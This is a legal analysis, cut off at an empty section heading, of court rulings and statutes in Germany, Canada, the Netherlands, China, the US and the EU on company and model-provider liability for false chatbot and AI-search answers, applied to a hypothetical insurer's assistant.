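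A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, sent Aesthetify a warning letter demanding €260 in costs and a signed promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off and had it corrected but did not sign or pay, so the association sued. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point.

The case turned on Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which forbids misleading commercial acts that could lead consumers to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. For the Act to apply, the false answers had to be Aesthetify's own conduct. The court reasoned as follows:

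1. A company's conduct includes what it does by technical means. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, had applied this idea to software that generated contracts from a user's answers.
2. Aesthetify operated the chatbot on its own website and had a decisive influence on how it communicated with patients.
3. The chatbot was therefore a tool that Aesthetify used to talk to potential patients, and its answers were Aesthetify's own commercial acts.

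The contract software assembled passages that people had written in advance, whereas a language model can produce a sentence that nobody wrote or approved. The court acknowledged that there might be such a difference but considered it legally irrelevant, since both programs handled each request without human involvement.

The court prohibited Aesthetify from using the three titles for its directors and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. It also ordered the company to pay the €260. No patients were involved in the case, so none received compensation. The association did not have to show that anyone had booked a treatment because of the answers, so this kind of claim can succeed before a customer has lost any money.

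DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as holding the two doctors liable, but the judgment is against their company. The directors would face a personal penalty only if the company broke the order and a court imposed detention, which they would have to serve.

The ruling may still be overturned. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because, according to DLA Piper, the question was new. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June 2026. In the meantime, the association can enforce the prohibitions if it deposits security of €10,000 for each.

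### "The chatbot acted on its own"

Air Canada argued before a tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions," and called it "a remarkable submission." He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there. *AB 316* (2025), the Senate Rules Committee's analysis of a California bill, quotes a BBC article that wrongly attributes the "separate legal entity" phrase to Air Canada.

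Aesthetify made the argument more carefully. It claimed that no human decision lay behind its chatbot's answers, because the chatbot calculated them from statistical probabilities and nobody controlled individual replies. It also argued that nobody could tell whether the false titles came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination.

The court was willing to assume that all replies were automatic and that outsiders could not trace how the chatbot arrived at them. It still treated the answers as the company's own, because people had decided to put the chatbot on the website and had chosen how to set it up. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports that a Munich court has treated Google's AI Overviews in much the same way.

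Under this reasoning, customers do not have to find out what caused the error, which they would have no way of doing. A court that followed the Hamm ruling would treat the physiotherapy answer as the insurer's, whatever the cause. The insurer would still need to know the cause to fix the assistant or to argue that a supplier should share the cost.

### "Another company built it"

Unlike Air Canada, Aesthetify raised this defense. It failed because the court treated the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct, regardless of who had programmed the software. The Unfair Competition Act also makes a business responsible for violations by people acting on its behalf, and the court applied this rule to the IT firm. In assessing what a careful operator would have anticipated, the court considered both Aesthetify and its contractor. Hiring experts therefore did not lower the standard for the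 clinic, and a mistake by those experts would have counted against it.

The maker of the underlying model was not a party to the case. A model provider that serves thousands of businesses on standard terms has a looser connection to a clinic than a developer the clinic hires, so it is less clear that the provider acts on the clinic's behalf. The court did not have to decide that question because it could attribute the chatbot's answers to Aesthetify directly.

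The reasoning fits the insurer's case well because the insurer chose to offer the assistant and can switch it off. A contract making the software firm responsible for accuracy would not change what the customer can claim from the insurer, though it might help the insurer recover the money afterward.

Dutch regulators also address the company that uses the chatbot. In Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025), the data protection and consumer authorities called on organizations to ensure that their chatbots do not give incorrect, evasive or misleading information, and to always let customers speak to an employee. ACM (2026), the consumer authority, expected to finish joint guidelines on customer-service chatbots in the fall of 2026.

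### The easy fix

After the warning letter, Aesthetify had the model instructed to answer neutrally when a question contained the word *Facharzt* (medical specialist), and had a filter added to remove that word from finished replies. Both safeguards worked, and the court concluded from them that Aesthetify evidently had enough control over the chatbot for its answers to count as the company's own, and that it could have added the same safeguards before launch.

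The court reached the second conclusion in a fallback argument. Aesthetify had relied on cases about businesses that must take reasonable steps against other people's violations, such as online marketplaces whose sellers break the law. The court held that those cases did not apply, because a chatbot is not another person, but added that Aesthetify would have lost under them anyway. People considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, and Aesthetify knew this because it advertised the titles of its other doctors. Health care also requires particularly strict standards. A conscientious company would therefore have expected the question and seen that the chatbot might invent an answer.

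Blocking a word is easy once someone has complained about it, but a clinic's chatbot could also be wrong about prices, side effects, recovery times and much else. A separate filter for each subject would leave the chatbot able to answer few questions. Aesthetify's filter presumably also removes the word from correct answers about doctors who hold a specialist title.

The court relied on the question being predictable and important to patients. It did not require companies to prevent every error they could later fix, and it left open whether a company would be responsible for a false answer that a user had provoked with a leading question. "Does my policy cover physiotherapy?" is neutral and among the most predictable questions a health insurer could receive. An insurer that had never tested its assistant on such questions would have trouble arguing that it could not have foreseen a wrong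 answer.

DLA Piper suggests that the two rulings may point to a trend in which courts "effectively" hold companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. This is a fair description of the German order, which the association obtained without having to prove carelessness. It is less accurate for the Canadian ruling, because Moffatt still had to prove negligence, though Air Canada made that easier by submitting so little evidence.

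### "The right answer was elsewhere"

Air Canada pointed out that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on its bereavement page, which the chatbot's reply linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Aesthetify argued that patients would also look at the doctors' profiles on its site, which were accurate. The court did not discuss the profiles separately, but it had no doubt that the false titles could influence a patient's choice.

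A company has a much stronger defence if the conversation itself contains the correct information. Kifid (2026), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, considered a claim against the online bank Bunq. A customer wanted to stop a company she distrusted from debiting her account. The bank's chatbot suggested several options, including blocking the company or moving her money to her savings account. She moved the money, but the savings account allowed only two withdrawals a month, so she could not fully use her savings from mid-May until August 2025. She claimed €8,159.66, partly because the chatbot had not told her about the limit.

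According to the chat log, however, the chatbot had told her immediately after describing the transfer that she had two withdrawals left that month. Kifid therefore found that she had not shown the advice to be wrong or incomplete, and rejected her claim for damages. The warning was fairly weak, since a customer could read it without realizing that the same limit would apply in June and July. Kifid nevertheless decided that she bore the risk of overlooking it.

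The Dutch ruling also shows how attributing a chatbot's statements to a company can help the company. Kifid treated the warning from the bank's chatbot as the bank's own, just as the Canadian tribunal treated the mistake by the airline's chatbot as the airline's.

For the insurer's assistant, a link to the full policy would therefore be weak protection if the reply itself promised ten sessions and omitted the referral. A reply that included the words "after referral by a doctor" would be much safer, even if the customer skimmed past them. The software firm can design the assistant to include such conditions, and should keep logs showing whether each reply did. Moffatt won with a screenshot of the chat, and without logs an insurer would have to rely on whatever the customer had saved.

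### "Users know that AI makes mistakes"

Aesthetify argued that its chatbot's false answers could not influence patients, because people know that chatbots make mistakes and need to check the answers. The court rejected this argument, both for people in general and for the clinic's patients. In its view, many consumers particularly trust computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. It added that if Aesthetify had expected patients to distrust the chatbot, the company would hardly have put it on its website.

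The point about Aesthetify's own expectations is the more convincing of the two. The judges cited no survey for their view of what consumers believe, and public attitudes may change as people gain experience with AI. But whatever people think of chatbots in general, a business that invites customers to ask about its own services is encouraging them to rely on the answers.

In Moffatt's case, the tribunal does not record Air Canada making a similar argument. Neither ruling discusses a warning displayed next to the chat, so how much protection a clear and specific warning would give remains unsettled. A customer can know that chatbots sometimes invent things and still have no reason to doubt a particular answer. The insurer's customer might have seen nothing suspicious in "ten sessions a year," especially since that had been the correct rule until January.

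### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has prohibited one of these defenses. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (AB 316, 2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm." In the physiotherapy case, this would cover the model provider, the software firm and the insurer. The law firm Baker Botts says the law has been in force since 1 January 2026 and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted."

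The prohibition was largely preventive. According to the Senate Rules Committee analysis, no defendant was known to have used the defense successfully, though Air Canada, for example, had tried. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce did not object to the bill's purpose, but they feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system worked, including evidence that a defendant might need to show that someone else was at fault.

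The final text addresses that concern by still allowing defendants to raise any other defense and present evidence on causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of "any other person or entity." The table shows how this would probably apply if the insurer's customer sued in California.

| The insurer's argument | Does AB 316 allow it? |
|---|---|
| "The assistant made up the answer by itself, so we are not responsible." | No |
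| "The customer read the referral rule before booking, so the answer did not cause the loss." | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| "A careful insurer could not have foreseen this error." | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The software firm's search ignored the date of the document." | Yes, as evidence of another company's fault |

The first and third arguments are hard to tell apart. An insurer can't blame the assistant's autonomy, but it can use much the same facts to argue that nobody could have predicted the answer. AB 316 also doesn't create a new right to compensation, so the customer still needs a legal claim, such as negligence, and has to prove each part of it.

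As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no US decision similar to the Canadian and German ones. The closest cases it found concerned chatbots that had allegedly practiced medicine or law without a license.

Moffatt, the German consumer association and the Bunq customer each brought a claim only against the company that offered the chatbot, and none of the three rulings assigned blame to a supplier. Under AB 316, the insurer could present evidence that the software firm or the model provider was at fault, even if the customer had sued neither of them. The statute does not specify how a court should divide the blame, or whether the customer could still collect the full amount from the insurer. The insurer would also need evidence of what went wrong, and much of it may be in logs that only its suppliers hold.

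## When is a model developer liable for a false answer?

People have also sued the companies that train models, but nearly always over products those companies ran themselves, such as ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews. The rulings therefore do not settle what a company owes when it only supplies the model, as the AI company behind the insurer's assistant does.

Most of these cases also differ from the physiotherapy case in who is complaining. The claimants are usually people or companies that a chatbot made false claims about, and they rely on laws that protect reputations. The insurer's customer, who believed a false answer about a policy, could not use those laws. For comparison, suppose another customer asks the assistant about a local physiotherapy clinic, and it replies that the insurer dropped the clinic for billing fraud, when the insurer actually dropped a different clinic with a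 similar name.

### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

A Munich court has dealt with a similar mix-up. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the German online bookshop Verlagshaus24 together with the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam), which Google's search box had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. A second search six days later produced a similar text. According to the overviews, the shop lured customers into subscriptions and billed them after phone calls that never took place. The overviews also linked the shop to companies it had no connection with. Their first source was a law firm's article that did not mention the shop or its owner.

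The publishing house that owns the shop and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still returned much the same text. On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I prohibited Google from making most of the disputed claims and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The judgment, LG München I (2026), is an interim injunction, which a court can grant on less evidence than a full trial requires.

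German law distinguishes between companies that make a false statement and companies that help spread one. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that an ordinary search engine is an "indirect interferer", liable only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. Google argued that this lighter rule covered its overviews too. The court treated Google as a direct interferer instead, on three grounds:

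1. The overviews used their own words and structure. They answered "Yes," listed features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do, which goes well beyond showing links.
2. They contained claims that none of the linked pages made, such as the connection to the other companies. The court put the most emphasis on this ground.
3. The lighter rule would have left the publishers without adequate protection. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the claims, and Google would have had to remove only what was obviously unlawful.

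The second and third grounds concern invented claims, but the order also covers some claims that may have come from real web pages. Google pointed to online reviews in which customers complained about, for example, unjustified payment demands. The court held that Google had adopted these accusations by writing its own statements from them. Google therefore had to show that the accusations were probably true, and reviews by unknown users were not enough. A court can therefore issue an order against a company for publishing a summary that roughly matches its sources.

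In earlier rulings, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had not required search engines to check pages in advance, because people could not use the internet without search engines and a search engine cannot investigate what other people publish. The Munich court found that neither reason applied, because links already make the internet usable and Google could check an overview against the pages it drew on without contacting anyone. Google had not done so even after the complaints.

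The court was describing a check that application builders use to catch unsupported claims, which compares the reply with its source. This check had a good chance of working here because the law firm's article never named the publishers. The court did not consider how many errors such a check misses or how many correct answers it blocks, so the finding is weaker support for the claim that Google could catch every false overview. The court also left open whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained twice.

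By the time of the hearing, a newer version of the overview warned readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not signed a binding promise to stop, and nobody could be sure that its algorithms would not produce the old claims again.

The court refused to prohibit two claims about the publishers. The first was that they worked with a debt collection company. The court did not consider this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The second was that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained that claim, and the court would not prohibit a conclusion that readers might draw for themselves. Google has to pay 80 percent of the court costs.

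PPC Land, a marketing news site, says the judgment can be appealed. But an appeal in interim proceedings cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, so that court may address AI answers for the first time in the case about Aesthetify's chatbot.

### Other German orders against Google and xAI

In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false Google AI Overview could in principle violate competition law, but it dismissed a surgeon's claim because the overview at issue was not false, according to PPC Land.

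A court in Aachen had ruled against Google by early October 2026, this time over AI Mode, a part of Google Search in which a model writes longer answers. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes how a search for a doctor's name and the word *Freistellung* (release from duties) produced an answer about a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. The doctor wrote to Google on the day he learned of the answer, and Google told him it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September also had no effect. The interim order, also reported in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), does not settle whether Google must check answers before anyone complains, since the doctor had complained twice.

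A Hamburg court reached a similar result against xAI with much shorter reasoning. xAI develops the chatbot Grok and operates the account through which Grok replies to people on the social network X. In August 2025 Grok posted a list of German organizations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding, including Campact, a campaigning group that denies receiving any. LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited xAI from spreading the claim because xAI had adopted Grok's statement by presenting it on its account. The court also expected users to give Grok's statements particular weight, since Grok's own output describes them as fact-based.

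xAI had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing to show that the claim was true, so the court treated it as false. The order is therefore a thin precedent on how to judge whether an AI answer is accurate. It is more useful on attribution, because its reasoning depends entirely on xAI having run the account. If another company had run the account on a model rented from xAI, the same reasoning would have made that company responsible. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims*, an incident database entry from March 2026, describes a Hamburg ruling on the same claim but does not make clear whether this was a second decision.

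### The false university answer in Hangzhou

In a Chinese case, the plaintiff had asked the question himself. In 2025 he asked a general-purpose chat app about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he tried to correct the app, it insisted that it was right, told him he would receive 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if the answer was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. The defendant had both trained the model and operated the app.

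The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026, which cannot be right if the court announced on 29 December that the judgment was final.

The promise of compensation did not bind the operator. Under Chinese law an AI system cannot make a promise itself, and the court found that the app was not the operator's agent, representative or messenger. The operator had not programmed it to offer compensation either. The court added that the user could not reasonably rely on such a promise, because a model's answers are uncertain. Air Canada lost when it tried to disclaim its chatbot's answer, but that answer described the airline's own fares, while the Hangzhou app offered money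 that nobody at the company had decided to pay.

The false campus information raised a separate question, whether the user had to show that the operator was at fault. He did, because the court classified generative AI as a service. Strict liability in China applies to products, and the court reasoned that AI answers lack the stable, standardized qualities that an inspector could test. It also feared that strict liability would hold back innovation. (The EU has taken the opposite view in its revised product liability rules, which cover software.)

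The court then divided the operator's duty of care into three parts:

- For illegal or harmful content, a provider has strict duties to review what its service generates. For ordinary factual errors, Chinese rules require effective measures to improve accuracy but do not require every answer to be correct.
- A provider must tell users prominently that AI wrote the content and that it may be wrong. Professional questions that affect someone's safety or property call for a more specific warning at the right moment.
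- A provider must use the technical measures that are standard in its industry, so that its service is at least as reliable as the market average. Health care, psychological counseling and emotional companionship call for more.

The court found the operator not at fault. The operator had displayed warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. It had also completed the required government security assessments and shown that it used several layers of safeguards. The court emphasized that the user had suffered no actual harm, so a case in which someone lost money or became ill could end differently.

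The market-average test is weak because a provider whose model guesses when it should abstain still meets the standard if every other provider's model guesses as often. Security assessments are also poor evidence of how often a model gets a university campus wrong. The test would be more effective if courts compared measured error rates, which differ widely even among leading models.

### What the Supreme People's Court added

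On 7 September 2026, China's highest court issued Opinions containing 24 provisions on AI disputes. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Opinions are a policy document that creates no new law but guides how courts nationwide apply existing law.

The Opinions make ordinary fault liability the general rule for harm caused by AI, unless another law provides otherwise. The claimant normally has to prove fault. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it poses, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how well each party could foresee and control the risk. The last factor matters most when the model provider and the application builder are separate parties, because it allows a court to expect different things from each.

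A provider may also be liable if it does not act promptly after receiving proper notice that its service is generating content that violates someone's personality rights. Google's refusal to act in the Aachen case would also count against it in a Chinese court.

The German and Chinese approaches seem closer than the outcomes suggest. The German claimants wanted orders to stop a statement, which German law grants without proof of fault, while the Hangzhou user wanted money. Claimants seeking damages for a violation of personality rights in Germany generally have to prove fault too, and neither the Munich nor the Hamburg court had to decide whether Google or xAI had been careless.

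### Warnings and fault in *Walters v. OpenAI*

In the United States, radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. After discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial. Delaware judge Meghan Adams discusses the decision in her opinion in *Starbuck v. Google* (2026).

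The Georgia court concluded that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's statement as fact, partly because OpenAI had displayed warnings about accuracy. The court also considered that the journalist himself had not believed the statement.

Second, the warnings counted against a finding of fault. Under US constitutional law, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The court found this insufficient because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

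Although a model provider nearly always knows that its model makes some mistakes, it almost never knows about a specific one in advance. If courts require knowledge of the specific mistake, public figures will rarely win a lawsuit over the first time a model gives a false answer about them. Their chances improve once they have told the company about the mistake.

### What *Starbuck v. Google* left for later

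Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges in a lawsuit that Google's AI products falsely described him as a sex offender and as a participant in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol, among other things. According to his complaint, he told Google about the problem before it produced the answers he sued over. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, corresponded with a Google employee, and wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 answers in the lawsuit all came later, between 14 August and 17 October 2025.

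Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the case as about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. Bard's answers are part of the background, but Google had merged Bard into Gemini long before the 22 answers appeared.

On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. Delaware's threshold at this stage is low, so she had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and ask only whether he could conceivably win. Google had argued that he had not shown who had read the answers, that its warnings would have stopped a reasonable person from believing them, and that nobody at Google had acted with actual malice.

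Adams distinguished *Walters* mainly by its procedural stage. The Georgia court had evidence of which warnings OpenAI displayed and how, whereas Google wanted her to assume those facts about its own warnings. She left the warnings for later, when the parties can establish who saw which one. The two letters also set the cases apart. If they identified the same false claims, reached the people responsible for Google's AI, and led to no correction, they would be evidence of actual malice. Adams had not seen the letters, so much of the case could depend on their wording.

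Starbuck will also have to identify the people responsible for the publication, because a public figure who sues a company has to prove that those individuals acted with actual malice. At a newspaper, they might be a reporter and an editor. It is much less clear who is responsible for a sentence that a model generated for one user. Google argued that notifying its legal department was not enough, but Adams would not rule out that the department was responsible, since many people help to create and manage an AI product.

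Some of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot. It allegedly told him that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately biased it against people whose politics the company's executives disliked. Adams accepted both statements as possible at this stage. The statements are poor evidence, because a language model does not normally have access to such records and can invent a precise number just as it can invent a criminal conviction. Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

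The decision leaves open whether an AI answer can be defamatory. Google conceded that point for the purposes of its motion, and Adams took no position on it. Google also did not base the motion on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Starbuck and Meta settled his earlier case against the company, which was over similar false claims.

### A lawsuit over medical advice

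A false answer can also injure the person who reads it. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California in 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

A user who sues OpenAI and says ChatGPT's medical advice delayed his treatment does not need to prove damage to his reputation, so actual malice should not matter. He will probably have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that the advice caused the delay. OpenAI's terms say its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating health conditions, but he can argue that a general disclaimer should not protect OpenAI much if ChatGPT gives detailed medical advice. California's AB 316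 would prevent OpenAI from arguing that ChatGPT caused the harm autonomously.

This case could reveal more than the defamation cases about the care a model provider owes, because a court would have to examine how OpenAI trained and tested ChatGPT on medical questions. But like the others, it concerns a product that the model provider runs itself.

### How the three countries compare

| Question | Germany | China | United States |
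|---|---|---|---|
| Whose statement is the answer? | Google's or xAI's own, because each presented it to the public | In Hangzhou, the app's promise was not the operator's | Undecided in *Starbuck*, where Google conceded for its motion that an AI answer can be defamatory |
| What care does the company owe? | Fault is irrelevant to an order to stop | Standard accuracy measures, with more in areas such as health; prompt action after notice of a personality rights violation | A public figure must prove knowledge or recklessness; in Tennessee, for example, a private person can rely on negligence |
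| What is a warning worth? | Little so far | It is part of the duty of care, and it helped the operator win | It can defeat a claim if the evidence shows that readers saw it |

German law on warnings is less settled than the table suggests. Google argued in Munich that users know not to trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement through further research does not normally protect whoever made it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without the article underneath. But it also noted that the overviews did not indicate that they might be unreliable. A company that put a clear warning inside the answer could therefore try to distinguish its case, although the rest of the court's reasoning would still be against it.

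### The supplier of the insurer's model

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, suggests that the Munich decision could apply to every AI answer engine if it stands. That is plausible for products that search the web and write an answer under their operator's name. The decision is harder to apply to a model provider whose name the reader never sees.

In the clinic example, the Munich court's reasoning would apply to more than one company. The court held Google responsible because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and because only Google could influence both the service and its algorithms. Here the insurer offers the assistant, the software firm controls the search and instructions, and the model provider controls the model. The Hamburg court's reasoning is simpler and would make the insurer responsible because the statement appeared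 on the insurer's website. Vetrugno similarly reads the German rulings as covering any company that places a generative system between itself and the public.

The model provider could still be an indirect interferer, a category that in German law includes anyone who knowingly contributes to a violation and has the legal means to prevent it. If courts treated model providers like search engines, the provider's duty to act would begin when the clinic notified it of an obvious violation. The provider might then forward the complaint to the software firm or, in an extreme case, suspend the firm's access.

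The model provider could also, in theory, compare replies with their sources, since the retrieved passages pass through its machines. But the software firm can block a false sentence about one clinic much more easily, and German courts consider whether it is reasonable to expect a company to prevent the violation. The concern about leaving victims unprotected is also a weaker reason to hold the model provider liable, because the clinic can sue the insurer.

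A Chinese court might start from the duties in the Hangzhou case. China's rules on generative AI define a service provider to include companies that offer the technology through a programming interface, so a company that rents out its model is not exempt from those duties for that reason alone. Under the Opinions, the court would then consider what the provider could foresee and control. The provider could hardly foresee that the insurer would leave last year's policy in the document collection. The court would have a stronger basis for finding fault if the model often dropped conditions from current documents. The customer would still need evidence that the model was less reliable than the market average, and Zhao mentions a rule that can require developers to produce internal records, but only for copyright cases.

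In the United States, the clinic would first have to prove that the model provider, and not just the insurer, had published the statement. None of the decisions so far resolves that question. If the clinic is not a public figure, it might have to prove only negligence. A letter telling the model provider about the error could help, as it may help Starbuck, because the provider could no longer claim it didn't know.

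A warning in the model provider's terms would give the provider little protection under the reasoning in *Walters*, which depended on what the reader saw. The software firm accepted those terms, but the insurer's customer has probably never seen them. Model providers therefore have a practical reason to require application builders to pass warnings on, as an earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms did.

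The physiotherapy customer's case is closer to the Hangzhou user's, since both asked a question and received a false answer. But the Hangzhou user asked about a university using a general chat app that had no connection to it, while the customer asked an insurer about its own policy. The customer could therefore reasonably rely on the insurer. It is much harder to argue that the customer relied on the model provider, which the insurer's website does not name.

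## Can the loss be passed back to the supplier of the model?

A product liability claim doesn't depend on whom the customer trusted, so the customer could bring one against a model provider they have never heard of. Alternatively, the insurer could compensate the customer and try to recover the money from the software firm, which could then try to recover it from the model provider.

The result depends heavily on what the customer lost. Suppose one customer books ten sessions because the assistant left out the referral rule, and has to pay a €900 bill. Another has just had knee surgery and asks whether the policy covers physiotherapy, and the assistant wrongly says no. The customer can't afford the sessions, skips them, and never regains full movement in the knee.

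### Software as a product

In the EU, the most direct way to hold the model provider liable is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. Software is now expressly a product, whether installed or used over the internet, and developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*.

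The old rules still apply to earlier products. An update can bring such a product under the new directive only if it is a "substantial modification", which usually means an unforeseen change that increases the risk. A routine switch to a newer model probably doesn't qualify, because builders expect such updates. An assistant launched in November 2026 could therefore stay under the 1985 rules, which don't mention software.

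The new directive compensates people, not companies, and covers three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- destroyed or corrupted data that the owner doesn't use for work

The directive also covers losses that follow from such damage, including medical costs and lost income, but not pure economic loss. The customer with the €900 bill therefore can't use it against anyone, and neither could someone in Moffatt's position who had overpaid for a flight. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The customer with the knee injury can at least bring a claim, because the directive covers that damage.

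### Whom the injured customer could sue

The software firm is the manufacturer of the assistant, and the insurer may also count as one if it commissioned the assistant or put its own name on it. The model provider can be liable as the manufacturer of a component, which can be software or a digital service built into a product. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) gives the example of an automated car that hits someone because of its AI component, in which case the company behind the model would be liable alongside the carmaker.

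A component maker is liable only if its component was defective and made the finished product defective. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for its own mistakes and for defects in the components. When several companies are liable, the customer can collect the full amount from any of them, which matters if a small software firm runs out of money. If the model provider is based outside the EU, the customer can also sue its importer or its authorized representative in the EU.

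The model provider has three main defenses:

- **The builder's design or instructions caused the defect.** This could work if the software firm's search missed the right clause, or if the firm forced the model to answer only "yes" or "no."
- **The defect arose after the model went on the market.** A provider can't use this defense for defects in software or updates that it still controls, and it normally controls a model it rents out.
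- **Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge.** That would be hard to argue about hallucination, since providers publish hallucination rates themselves.

The provider cannot use its contract with the software firm as a defense against the injured customer, because under the directive a contract cannot limit what an injured person can claim.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which can include open models. A firm that builds a commercial product on an exempt model is liable for the model's defects, but the model's developer is not. A large company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid services might have trouble showing that it qualifies for the exemption.

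### The horseradish case

The model provider could also argue that a false answer is information, which one of the directive's recitals excludes from the definition of a product. Recitals are the introductory paragraphs that explain an EU law. This one gives media files and e-books as examples of information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) supports the argument. In December 2016 an Austrian newspaper advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether the newspaper was a defective product.

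The EU court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product. Whether a product is defective depends on its own characteristics, including its presentation and use, and the advice was about horseradish, not the newspaper. The advice was a service, and the newspaper was only the medium. The publisher, printer and author were therefore not strictly liable, though the reader could still bring a claim based on carelessness or contract.

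A false answer about an insurance policy looks similar, since it concerns the policy and not the software. But the newspaper only printed what its columnist had written, whereas a language model composes the answer. Bertuzzi adds that the ruling concerned a finished product, not a component. Bertuzzi also argues that a model might be a "related service", a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The directive's examples of related services include traffic data for a navigation system. Some information can therefore be part of a product, which weakens the argument that false information can never make a product defective.

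The European Law Institute is a research body whose earlier drafts influenced the directive. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), which it published, adapts the horseradish case to a social media platform that developed its own AI. It distinguishes information that software merely displays from harm that the software's own functions cause. The last column applies this distinction to the insurer's assistant.

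| What the AI does | The institute's view | Closest equivalent in the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a user's post with the wrong time, unchanged | Mere information, so no strict liability | The assistant displays an outdated clause word for word |
| Writes its own recipe with the wrong time | The AI's function caused the harm, so the directive applies | The model invents an exclusion for physiotherapy |
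| Selects the one wrong post among several correct ones, because of faulty training | The AI's function caused the harm, so the directive applies | The search picks an old clause although the current one is available |

The distinction makes sense because it is based on what the software contributed, but it would be hard to apply to retrieval products. The assistant's makers might avoid strict liability if it quoted an outdated exclusion exactly, but might face it if the assistant paraphrased the exclusion, even though the customer would be equally misled. The institute calls its approach tentative, and only the EU court can settle the question.

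### A car or a taxi?

The directive covers software that companies provide over the internet but not services as such. To separate the two, the European Law Institute suggests asking who uses the software. Someone who buys a car uses a product, while a taxi passenger receives a service from a company that uses the car. The institute proposes four questions, which give a fairly clear answer for the insurer's assistant:

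- Who chose this software over the alternatives? The insurer chose it, but the customer could have phoned instead.
- Who decides when to use it? The customer does.
- Who enters the questions? The customer does.
- Who checks the output first? Only the customer sees the reply before anyone acts on it.

Under this test, the assistant is probably a product. If an employee asked the assistant the question and passed on the answer, the insurer would be providing a service, but its suppliers could still be liable. In one of the institute's examples, a hospital uses a medical AI system that misses a patient's cancer. The hospital provides a service, but the company that developed the system supplied a product.

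### Proving that the model was defective

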